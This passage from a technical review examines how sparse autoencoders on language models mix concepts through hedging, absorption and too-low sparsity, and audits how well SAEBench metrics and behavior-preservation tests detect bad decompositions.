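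For an auditor, the cases a latent misses matter more than the average score. Suppose a latent appears to detect deceptive text, but certain common kinds of deception have their own latents. The general latent could fail to activate on those kinds, and the auditor couldn't tell this from the texts that activate it most.

### How hedging works

Absorption requires latents for both concepts. If the SAE is too narrow to have both, it can reduce its error by adding part of the missing concept to the atom of a related one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this with two concepts and a single latent.

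A short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when A is present. The decoder returns its offset when the latent is off, and the offset plus the atom when it is on. The squared error is lowest if each of these equals the average activation in that situation. The atom must therefore be the difference between the two averages, and the amount of B in it is

P(B | A) − P(B | no A)

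| Relation between A and B | P(B given A) | P(B given no A) | B in the atom for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained SAEs in *Feature Hedging* followed this pattern. The atom for A contained some B when the concepts were hierarchical or positively correlated, and a negative amount of B when they were negatively correlated. When the concepts were independent, the atom contained no B, but the offset contained B at a strength of 0.2. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing under a mild positive correlation, but had no effect in the hierarchical and negative cases because the added component did not make the latent fire more often.

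This calculation may also explain why Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts mix because they often occur together, and that correlation is at best a proxy. Their SAEs have no offset. Without one, the best atom is the average activation when the latent is on, so it contains B at strength P(B | A) even if the concepts are independent. With an offset, the atom contains B only if the two concepts are correlated. Real SAEs usually have an offset and can mix in any fraction of a concept, so correlation is probably the better guide to mixing in them. Under the whole-concept rule from the three-concept case, two independent concepts would merge only if each were present on more than half of all inputs, and few concepts in a language model are that common.

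To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the enlarged version and the original. If the old atoms contained parts of concepts that now have their own latents, the extra training should remove those parts. The researchers measured how far the old atoms had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, they found hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more at 4,096 or below.

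In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose direction changed most was one for "rel", an attribute used in such links, among other things. This change is what we would expect from hedging, though it is only one example.

Narrowing an SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging, so a researcher cannot avoid both problems by choosing the right width.

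### An L0 that is too low

Even an SAE with enough latents for every concept will mix them if too few latents can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used activations created from 50 known concepts with perpendicular directions and random correlations. The true L0, the average number of concepts present at once, was 11. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned all the concepts exactly.

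With an L0 of 5, every latent became a mixture of concepts. The researchers compared this SAE with one that had the true concepts as its dictionary and the same limit on L0. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the mixed dictionary and 4.88 for the true one. Researchers who chose between them by plotting error against sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

Poor optimization does not explain the result. In a smaller test with five concepts and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from that solution. They also prove, for two concepts and one active latent, that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when the concepts sometimes occur together.

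The proof includes an example in which concept A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Only one latent may be active per input. With the true atoms, the SAE leaves out one concept whenever both are present, so the error is 0.40. Tilting the first atom about 32° from A towards B lowers the error to 0.15.

The example keeps one atom fixed at B. If we instead keep the other fixed at A and change B to A + B, the two atoms reconstruct every input exactly with one active latent. Full absorption produces the same dictionary, so the named failures are not sharply separated. A strict limit on active latents and a hierarchy of concepts can both lead to this mixture.

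An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but less of it. In the test with 50 concepts, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18. Whether L0 falls or rises during training also matters. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right concepts, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. This suggests that raising L0 late in training does not reliably fix the mixing.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixed concepts in the dictionary itself. Atoms should point in more similar directions if many of them contain parts of the same concepts. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms was indeed lowest near an L0 of 11. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the similar-sized Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers built on a few latents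 also worked best near that L0.

Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If 200 is about right for these layers, most of the range from 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend is too low. But the evidence for 200 is indirect. On one Gemma layer, the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so it is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that one setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

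### What other designs pay

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the full width. The SAE must reconstruct each activation several times, using only the latents up to each cut-off:

loss = Σ over m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

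where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. They also add a small term that keeps latents from going permanently unused. An SAE with 32,768 latents might have cut-offs at 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The first 128 latents take part in all five reconstructions, so they do best if they represent common, general concepts. Later latents can add details.

Suppose "starts with S" is among the early latents and "short" is not. If the general latent stays off on "short", the small reconstruction contains neither concept and its squared error is 2, compared with 1 if the latent fires. Since "short" makes up 5% of inputs in the earlier example, absorption would add 0.05 to the small reconstruction's average error. In an artificial hierarchy with known concepts, an ordinary SAE's general latent stayed off whenever a specific one fired, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered both the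 general and specific concepts almost perfectly.

Bussmann and colleagues report less absorption on Gemma-2-2B, with slightly higher reconstruction error and a modest increase in training time. The *Feature Hedging* paper identifies another drawback. The early latents form a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. In the same example, "short" makes up a fifth of the words that start with S. If the general atom is exactly A, the average error of the small reconstruction is 0.05. If it is A + 0.2B, the error falls to 0.04. The term that discourages absorption therefore encourages a different kind of mixing.

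Absorption subtracts specific concepts from a general latent's encoder row and hedging adds them, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel by giving each small reconstruction an adjustable weight. In an artificial hierarchy with one small reconstruction, a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, setting each level's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger level improved several benchmark scores over a standard Matryoshka SAE. But they show that a single weight can't always balance the two errors for every general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

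A different design builds the hierarchy into the code. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns specific latents to general "parent" latents and lets a specific latent fire only if its parent does. If training had made "starts with S" the parent of "short", then "short" could never switch it off. On GPT-2, Tree SAEs had less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs with the same L0, and reconstructed better than both TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Their main drawback is a large number of dead latents, which never fire, because a specific latent is useless if its parent rarely fires or is the wrong one.

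Cao and colleagues also tested an SAE based on matching pursuit, a method that picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained in the activation. This SAE had the best reconstruction of all the designs but more absorption than the ordinary TopK SAE.

### Is it really a problem with the data?

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or the error requires changing the training data, "not the architecture or the optimizer". This is true within their model. The three-concept data contain 1.30 concepts per input, so the error and L0 of any monosemantic code must add up to at least 1.30, whatever its design. The mixed dictionary has a total of only 0.95.

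The argument is about the best possible codes, but trained SAEs may be far from the best. If so, a better design could improve all three quantities on the same data. The Tree SAE may be an example, since it had lower error and less absorption than a TopK SAE at equal L0. It isn't a strict counterexample, because nobody can calculate the polysemanticity measure for GPT-2 and absorption is only one kind of mixing.

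The conclusion also depends on measuring sparsity by the number of active latents. A hierarchical code can use fewer bits despite a higher L0, as with the code for animals and birds. With the frequencies used for "short", a code that encodes whether the specific concept is present only when the general one is present takes 0.99 bits per input. The absorbed code takes 1.01 bits if its latents are sent separately. In this example, measuring the rate in bits removes absorption's advantage on the same data.

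Changing the data can sometimes help. In the three-concept example, suppose we replace two thirds of the inputs that contain only A and B with inputs that contain A alone or B alone, in equal numbers. The joint dictionary's error rises to 0.45, above the 0.35 of the best monosemantic dictionaries, so the mixture is no longer the best choice. However, the lowest available error has risen from 0.25 to 0.35, and a monosemantic dictionary with two atoms still leaves out a concept.

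New data cannot separate the concepts in a strict hierarchy, because the specific concept never occurs without the general one. For example, every text that contains the word "short" contains a word that starts with S. Making "short" rarer in the training data would reduce the saving from absorption, but only removing it entirely would eliminate the saving. Researchers would also need to know which concepts to separate, and finding those concepts is usually the reason for training an SAE.

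Mencattini and colleagues call for architecture, optimization and data to work together. For many uses, the simplest option may be to accept a higher L0. In the artificial data with 50 concepts, increasing the number of active latents from 5 to 11 gave the correct dictionary without changing the data or the architecture. The six extra latents look worse on a sparsity plot, but each input did contain about 11 concepts.

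## Do the usual benchmark scores detect a bad decomposition?

A dictionary that mixes concepts can beat the true one on both error and L0, so researchers also score SAEs on tasks closer to their intended uses. SAEBench is the standard collection of such tasks. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and gave each one eight scores. A bad decomposition should do poorly on at least some of them.

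### What SAEBench measures

One of the eight scores is loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. Another is the absorption rate on the first-letter task. The other six concern single latents or small groups of them.

The auto-interpretability test covers 1,000 latents per SAE. For each one, a language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then receives the description and 14 unlabeled texts, four that activate the latent and ten random ones, and predicts which activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Few random texts activate any given latent, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 10/14, or 0.71.

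This test also tends to miss gaps in what a latent covers. For example, a latent for legal text may stay off on patents because another latent has absorbed them. The score would drop only if a patent were among the ten random texts.

Sparse probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept that people labeled in advance. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a text is in French or whether a biography describes a doctor. For each task, the researchers find the latent whose average strength differs most between the "yes" and "no" texts, train a simple classifier on that latent alone, and test it on new texts. They also run versions with two and five latents. Guessing gives about 0.5 accuracy. A classifier that uses the best single entry of Gemma's raw activation, without an SAE, gets 0.65.

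RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. It encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some of Tokyo's latent strengths into the code for Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. A training procedure chooses which latents to copy. After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit with no effect would get 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. A supervised method that can search for its own directions reaches 0.87.

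Three more tests involve removing a concept:

- In spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a classifier to recognize a profession from biographies in which, for example, all the doctors are men. The classifier can therefore rely on gender. They switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy on balanced data comes back.
- In targeted probe perturbation, they train one classifier for each of several professions and switch off the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is high if that classifier gets worse and the others do not.
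- In unlearning, they suppress latents that fire on texts about dangerous biology. The model should then fail questions on that subject but still answer others.

### Better reconstruction with worse scores elsewhere

Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other tests. Their main example is the Matryoshka SAE, whose early latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. At the same L0, it reconstructed less well than TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for every input, and BatchTopK, which fixes only the average over a batch. Yet at L0 values between about 40 and 200, it had the best scores on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

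Width has similarly mixed effects. As the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and auto-interpretability generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and spurious correlation removal got worse for most. A researcher who looked only at the first two scores would choose the widest SAE.

However, reconstruction is somewhat related to the other scores. The original ReLU design had the worst reconstruction and also did worse than the others on most of the remaining tests. Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing spurious correlations on Gemma, but not on the much smaller Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that Pythia represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

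Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction in the comparison by Cao and colleagues but more absorption than TopK SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* also lists strong reconstruction with poor SAEBench scores as a known pattern for this design on language models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench and knew its true concepts, so they could investigate the reason. About two thirds of these concepts form hierarchies in which a specific concept can occur only with its more general parent, and siblings never occur together. Some concepts are much more common than others, and an average input contains 34 concepts. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of concepts, because an SAE for a real language model presumably also has fewer latents than there are concepts.

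Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score an SAE in two ways. One pairs each atom with a different true concept and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The other is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its closest concept. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both despite poor explained variance, as on SAEBench. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed well without learning the true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to "superposition noise". The concepts' directions overlap, so an activation also has small components along the directions of absent concepts. Matching pursuit repeatedly chooses latents that lower the reconstruction error, so it can activate latents for absent concepts too.

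### Equal explained variance, different numbers of concepts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used simpler artificial data with more concepts per dimension. Its 3,200 concepts had random directions in 100 dimensions and occurred independently, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. The paper measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each concept's direction and the closest atom.

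When all the concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had an atom with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active atoms for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

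A rough calculation shows why the wrong atoms can reconstruct so well here. For any activation in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random atoms has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting that atom's contribution removes about 12% of the activation's squared length. If each of 20 successive picks removed the same share of what was left, less than a tenth of the squared length would remain. A random dictionary with a good search could therefore do better than 67%.

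In a second version, some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every concept equally. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 316,000, so the most common 8% of concepts make up about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% almost 99%. This explains why none of the SAEs needed the rarest concepts, but not why TopK's score was no higher than the others'. If the recovered concepts were the most common ones, those that only TopK found account for over 40% of the variance. The other designs must then have rebuilt much of that variance with atoms that match no single concept.

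The data contained no noise, so the true dictionary could have explained 100% of the variance. The experiment therefore shows that a dictionary can explain about 70% of the variance and still recover the true one very poorly, but it doesn't show that this can happen with a nearly perfect score. With real models, though, researchers can't tell whether 70% is low, because they don't know the highest score that a correct dictionary of a given size and L0 could reach.

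Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, with its hierarchies and correlations. In this table, similarity is the average cosine similarity between a true concept and its closest atom:

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Similarity, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Similarity, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
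| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

They read these results as confirming that explained variance can be high when recovery is poor, and several rows do show this. But apart from a near-tie, explained variance ranks the four designs in the right order. It would have been a good guide to which SAE to choose, even though its level is a poor measure of how many concepts that SAE has found.

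The table also conflicts with the benchmark's own results, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered concepts best. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. For now, only one of the two tests supports the claim that Matryoshka SAEs find truer concepts.

### Partly random SAEs on real activations

With a real model, nobody can count the recovered concepts. Korznikov and colleagues instead built SAEs that should be bad and checked whether the benchmark scores exposed them. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, keeping one part of each random:

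- In the frozen decoder, the atoms are random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's rows are random and never change. Training adjusts the thresholds and the atoms.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If a high score requires learned concepts, fully trained SAEs should clearly beat all three. In the main comparison, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

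Those figures take the best partly random SAE on each test, which is not always the same one. The separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 are more informative:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
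| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, while the soft-frozen one scored 0.73 on RAVEL but only 0.66 on probing. No single partly random SAE matched the trained one on every test. Korznikov and colleagues drew the atoms of the frozen decoder in this table from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which helped it. With atoms drawn evenly from all directions, its explained variance was 0.43.

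Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the gaps were statistically significant, using three training seeds for each kind of SAE. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. However, their margin on probing was often small.

The frozen decoder's probing result is understandable, because its encoder is fully trained and can learn to detect real concepts, and the probing test never uses the atoms. The frozen encoder's result is harder to explain, because a random direction determines what each latent responds to. Its score of 0.64 is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single entries of the raw activation. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track almost any broad topic by chance. About 30% of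 the frozen encoder's latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, in a version of the test where half of the texts activate the latent and guessing gives 0.5. One of these latents fired on words for kindness and other good qualities.

The frozen SAEs do worse on RAVEL than the headline suggests. An edit with no effect scores about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only a slight improvement, while the trained SAE scores 0.72. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues count these small gaps as support for their claim, but no SAE in those layers did much better than an edit with no effect, so the results can't show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones.

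### How random is a soft-frozen atom?

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL and nearly matched it on auto-interpretability, so much of the argument rests on how random its atoms really are. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Take an atom whose starting direction s is exactly perpendicular to a concept's direction t. The limit of 0.8 still permits the atom

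0.8s + 0.6t

because it has length one (0.64 + 0.36 = 1) and a similarity of 0.8 with s. Its similarity with the concept is 0.6, almost 30 times the typical value for a random direction. Training can therefore turn every atom by up to 37° towards something useful.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any atom can point exactly at a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must get its results from "vanishingly small adjustments" to random directions. The calculation rules out an exact match, but a turn of 37° is not vanishingly small, and a partial match of 0.6 is available for every concept.

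They also tried stricter limits. The second column below gives the highest similarity an atom could reach with a concept perpendicular to its start, which is √(1 − c²) for a limit of c. All the SAEs started from evenly distributed random directions:

| Minimum similarity with start | Highest similarity with the concept | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
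| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The RAVEL score falls as the atoms are given less freedom to move, and drops sharply, to 0.56, when they are frozen. That drop is larger than the usual variation between training seeds, but the differences among the 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 rows are not. So RAVEL detects random atoms but not atoms that are mostly random and point partly in a useful direction, perhaps because such atoms are good enough for the edits it tests. Probing scores show no steady decline, and are slightly higher for the frozen atoms than for the soft-frozen ones.

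The soft limit may also resemble the early stage of ordinary training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its atoms had barely moved from their random starting positions. This fits the earlier finding that reconstruction settles long before the dictionary does.

Another test is to randomize the language model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still found interpretable features, although these networks had learned nothing. This is probably because the input text has its own structure. Even a random network produces similar activations each time it processes the same word, so a latent can respond to that word consistently and a person can label it. An interpretable latent is therefore weak evidence that the network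 has learned the concept, let alone that it uses it.

### Shuffled atoms

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin damaged a finished SAE instead of restricting its training. He took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents and made two bad copies. In one, he shuffled the atoms, so that each latent now adds some other latent's direction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and tuned the threshold to keep L0 the same. He ran six tests on a reduced set of tasks:

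| Test | Original | Shuffled atoms | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing on a larger set of tasks, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

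Shuffling destroys the reconstruction, yet the probing tests and auto-interpretability gave the same scores as before. These tests depend only on when each latent fires and how strongly, which the encoder determines. They can therefore be evidence that a latent detects French text, but not that its atom is the direction in which the model represents French. Researchers who want to steer the model by adding that atom need the second to be true.

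Measures of hierarchy can have the same weakness. Researchers often treat one latent as the parent of another if it is on almost every time the other is. Cao and colleagues found that a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", qualified as the parent of a latent that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only weakly active on those words, and the two concepts have no evident connection. Another latent, which was on for 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, qualified as the parent of many others. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' atoms to point towards the more specific concept's direction, which they estimate with a separate classifier. In the time example, this requirement excluded the political latent.

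The SAE with random weights scored lower than the original on all six tests, so the benchmark can detect a completely random SAE. Still, its probing accuracy of 0.74 might look respectable to someone who didn't know what a random SAE scores. Its auto-interpretability score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 a judge would get by always answering "no", so the original SAE's 0.790 is less impressive than it seems.

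### Noise, training and known concepts

Chanin also checked for three properties that any good score should have. The score should hardly change when researchers repeat the test on the same SAE, improve as the SAE trains, and be higher for SAEs that recover more of the true concepts.

For the first check, he ran each test five times on one published SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

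| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on the larger set of tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A gap of 0.03 in one-latent probing, like the one in Korznikov and colleagues' headline result, would be within the noise for a single run of each SAE. Scores on the larger probing set vary much less because it has 113 tasks and tunes its classifiers more carefully. Targeted probe perturbation is so noisy that two SAEs' scores would have to differ by almost as much as the average score to be distinguishable from noise.

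Even a steady score can fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and computed 34 scores for every SAE. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the larger probing test, and RAVEL. On several of the other scores, a different variant ranked first with each seed. If a researcher ran such a test only once to compare variants this similar, the result would mostly reflect the random seeds.

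The reconstruction scores were also by far the best at telling SAEs apart. This may be one reason the field keeps relying on them, even though they don't measure whether the concepts are useful.

For the second check, Chanin followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 500 latents switched off, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on. With the usual 10 switched off, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. If these scores reliably measured SAE quality, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

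The third check used SynthSAEBench. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs and built artificial versions of three of the tests. He then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with their true ranking, which he based on the average similarity between matched atoms and concepts. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

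Sparse probing had correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 when the tasks involved concepts common enough for the SAEs to learn. But it barely distinguished between good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single concepts with over 99% accuracy, while their average similarity with the true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a near-perfect probing score even when its atoms differ substantially from the true concepts.

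Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting. Its correlation was higher, at 0.42, for concepts so rare that the SAEs were not expected to have latents for them, which is the reverse of what a good test should do. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 when it switched off 10 latents and −0.64 when it switched off 500.

Chanin also included a perfect SAE, whose atoms are the 4,096 most common true directions and whose latents have the right strengths. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, even with the usual 10 latents switched off. Switching off that many may be part of the reason. A perfect SAE can represent the unwanted concept with one latent, so switching off ten also removes up to nine others that the classifier may need. A worse SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents would lose less useful information.

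Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both of these tests to compare SAEs. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs somewhat, since two of their five wins on SAEBench came from these tests. Their other three wins, on absorption, probing and RAVEL, remain, though Chanin did not audit the absorption test. He recommends the larger probing set as the most reliable test he examined, but the SAE with shuffled atoms passed it perfectly.

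### Does auto-interpretability run backwards?

The third check couldn't include auto-interpretability, because artificial activations have no text for a language model to read. Mencattini and colleagues instead audited it using their theorem that stricter limits on mixing concepts can never reduce the lowest possible L0 or error. They infer that any valid measure of polysemanticity should show the same trade-off on real SAEs.

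They took the published SAEBench scores of Gemma SAEs and compared every pair in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both L0 and reconstruction error, and better on at least one. They reasoned that the SAE with the better numbers should get them through more mixing, so its latents should be no easier to interpret. They then counted how often each test rated that SAE as more interpretable. A valid measure should never do this, and random scores would do it half the time.

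| Test | Violations, TopK SAEs | Violations, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | 76% | 79% |
| Spurious correlation removal | 61% | 86% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 53% | 86% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that auto-interpretability is the most misleading test in the set. It is also the most expensive, and it needs a language model as judge.

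The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it concerns the best possible SAE within given limits, whereas the audit compares individual trained SAEs, which may be far from the best. Suppose we copy a good monosemantic SAE and turn each atom of the copy slightly in a random direction. The copy has the same L0 but a higher error, and it mixes concepts more. By the audit's rule, the original should mix concepts at least as much as the copy, because it has a lower error at the same L0. A perfectly accurate measure of polysemanticity would show that the original mixes them less, and the audit would count that as a violation.

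Applying the theorem strictly would not distinguish valid measures of polysemanticity from invalid ones either, because the theorem holds for any quantity. Its proof relies only on the fact that looser limits leave more SAEs to choose from. If we gave every SAE a random number and called it polysemanticity, the lowest number within a pair of limits would still never rise as the limits loosened.

Width is a likely explanation for the audit's 89%. Among TopK SAEs of the same width, those with fewer active latents normally have higher reconstruction error, so one SAE rarely beats another on both measures. A wider SAE can beat a narrower one on both, and Karvonen and colleagues found that auto-interpretability rises with width and often with greater sparsity.

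Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the score is for. Splitting produces narrower latents, which may be easier to describe than a general one, and a higher score would then correctly reflect that they are more readable. But absorption also gets worse with width, and a test based on a few activating texts and ten random ones will seldom include the cases that a latent misses. The auto-interpretability score can therefore rise while a growing number of latents have descriptions that are accurate for the texts that activate them but wrong for the cases they miss.

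## Is preserving the model's behavior a better test?

Most SAEBench tests examine single latents or small groups of them. Researchers can also test an SAE as a whole by putting its reconstructions into the language model and checking whether the model's predictions change. Reconstruction errors then count only if they change the output.

### The substitution test

The language model processes a text as usual up to one layer. At that layer, the researcher replaces each activation x with its reconstruction x̂, then runs the remaining layers with their weights unchanged. The original model gives probabilities p for each next token, and the model with the reconstructions gives probabilities q.

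One way to compare them is by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(t), where t is the token that comes next in the text. The damage is how much this exceeds the original model's loss. The other common measure is the KL divergence D_KL(p ‖ q), which compares the probabilities of all tokens.

Suppose the next token is "Rome" and the original model gives "Rome" 20%, "Paris" 70% and "London" 10%. With the reconstruction, the model gives "Rome" 20%, "Paris" 10% and "London" 70%. The cross-entropy for this token is unchanged, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 1.68 bits. Wes Gurnee prefers KL divergence for this reason in his post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024). A reader replied that changes among the wrong tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain, but also saw a case for explaining confident mistakes.

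Both measures resemble the distortion in the information bottleneck, which assumes an ideal decoder. Here the decoder is the rest of the network, so a reconstruction can keep all the relevant information and still fail if the later layers can't use it in that form.

The substitution test detects at least one fault that probing and auto-interpretability missed. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) randomly reassigned each latent's strength to another latent, using the same reassignment for every input. This kept L0 and all the strengths the same but put the strengths on the wrong atoms. In all three language models they tried, substitution then increased the loss by substantially more than it had before the reassignment.

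Testing the model's behavior can also reveal differences that explained variance doesn't show. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Explained variance was substantial in almost every layer. But for two of the three kinds of activation they studied, the model performed markedly worse with reconstructions from layers 2–4, then gradually better with those from later layers. Averaged over layers, raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally improved the model's performance.

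### Loss recovered and its baseline

A loss increase of 0.4 is hard to judge by itself, so many papers convert it into a percentage. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give the usual formula:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

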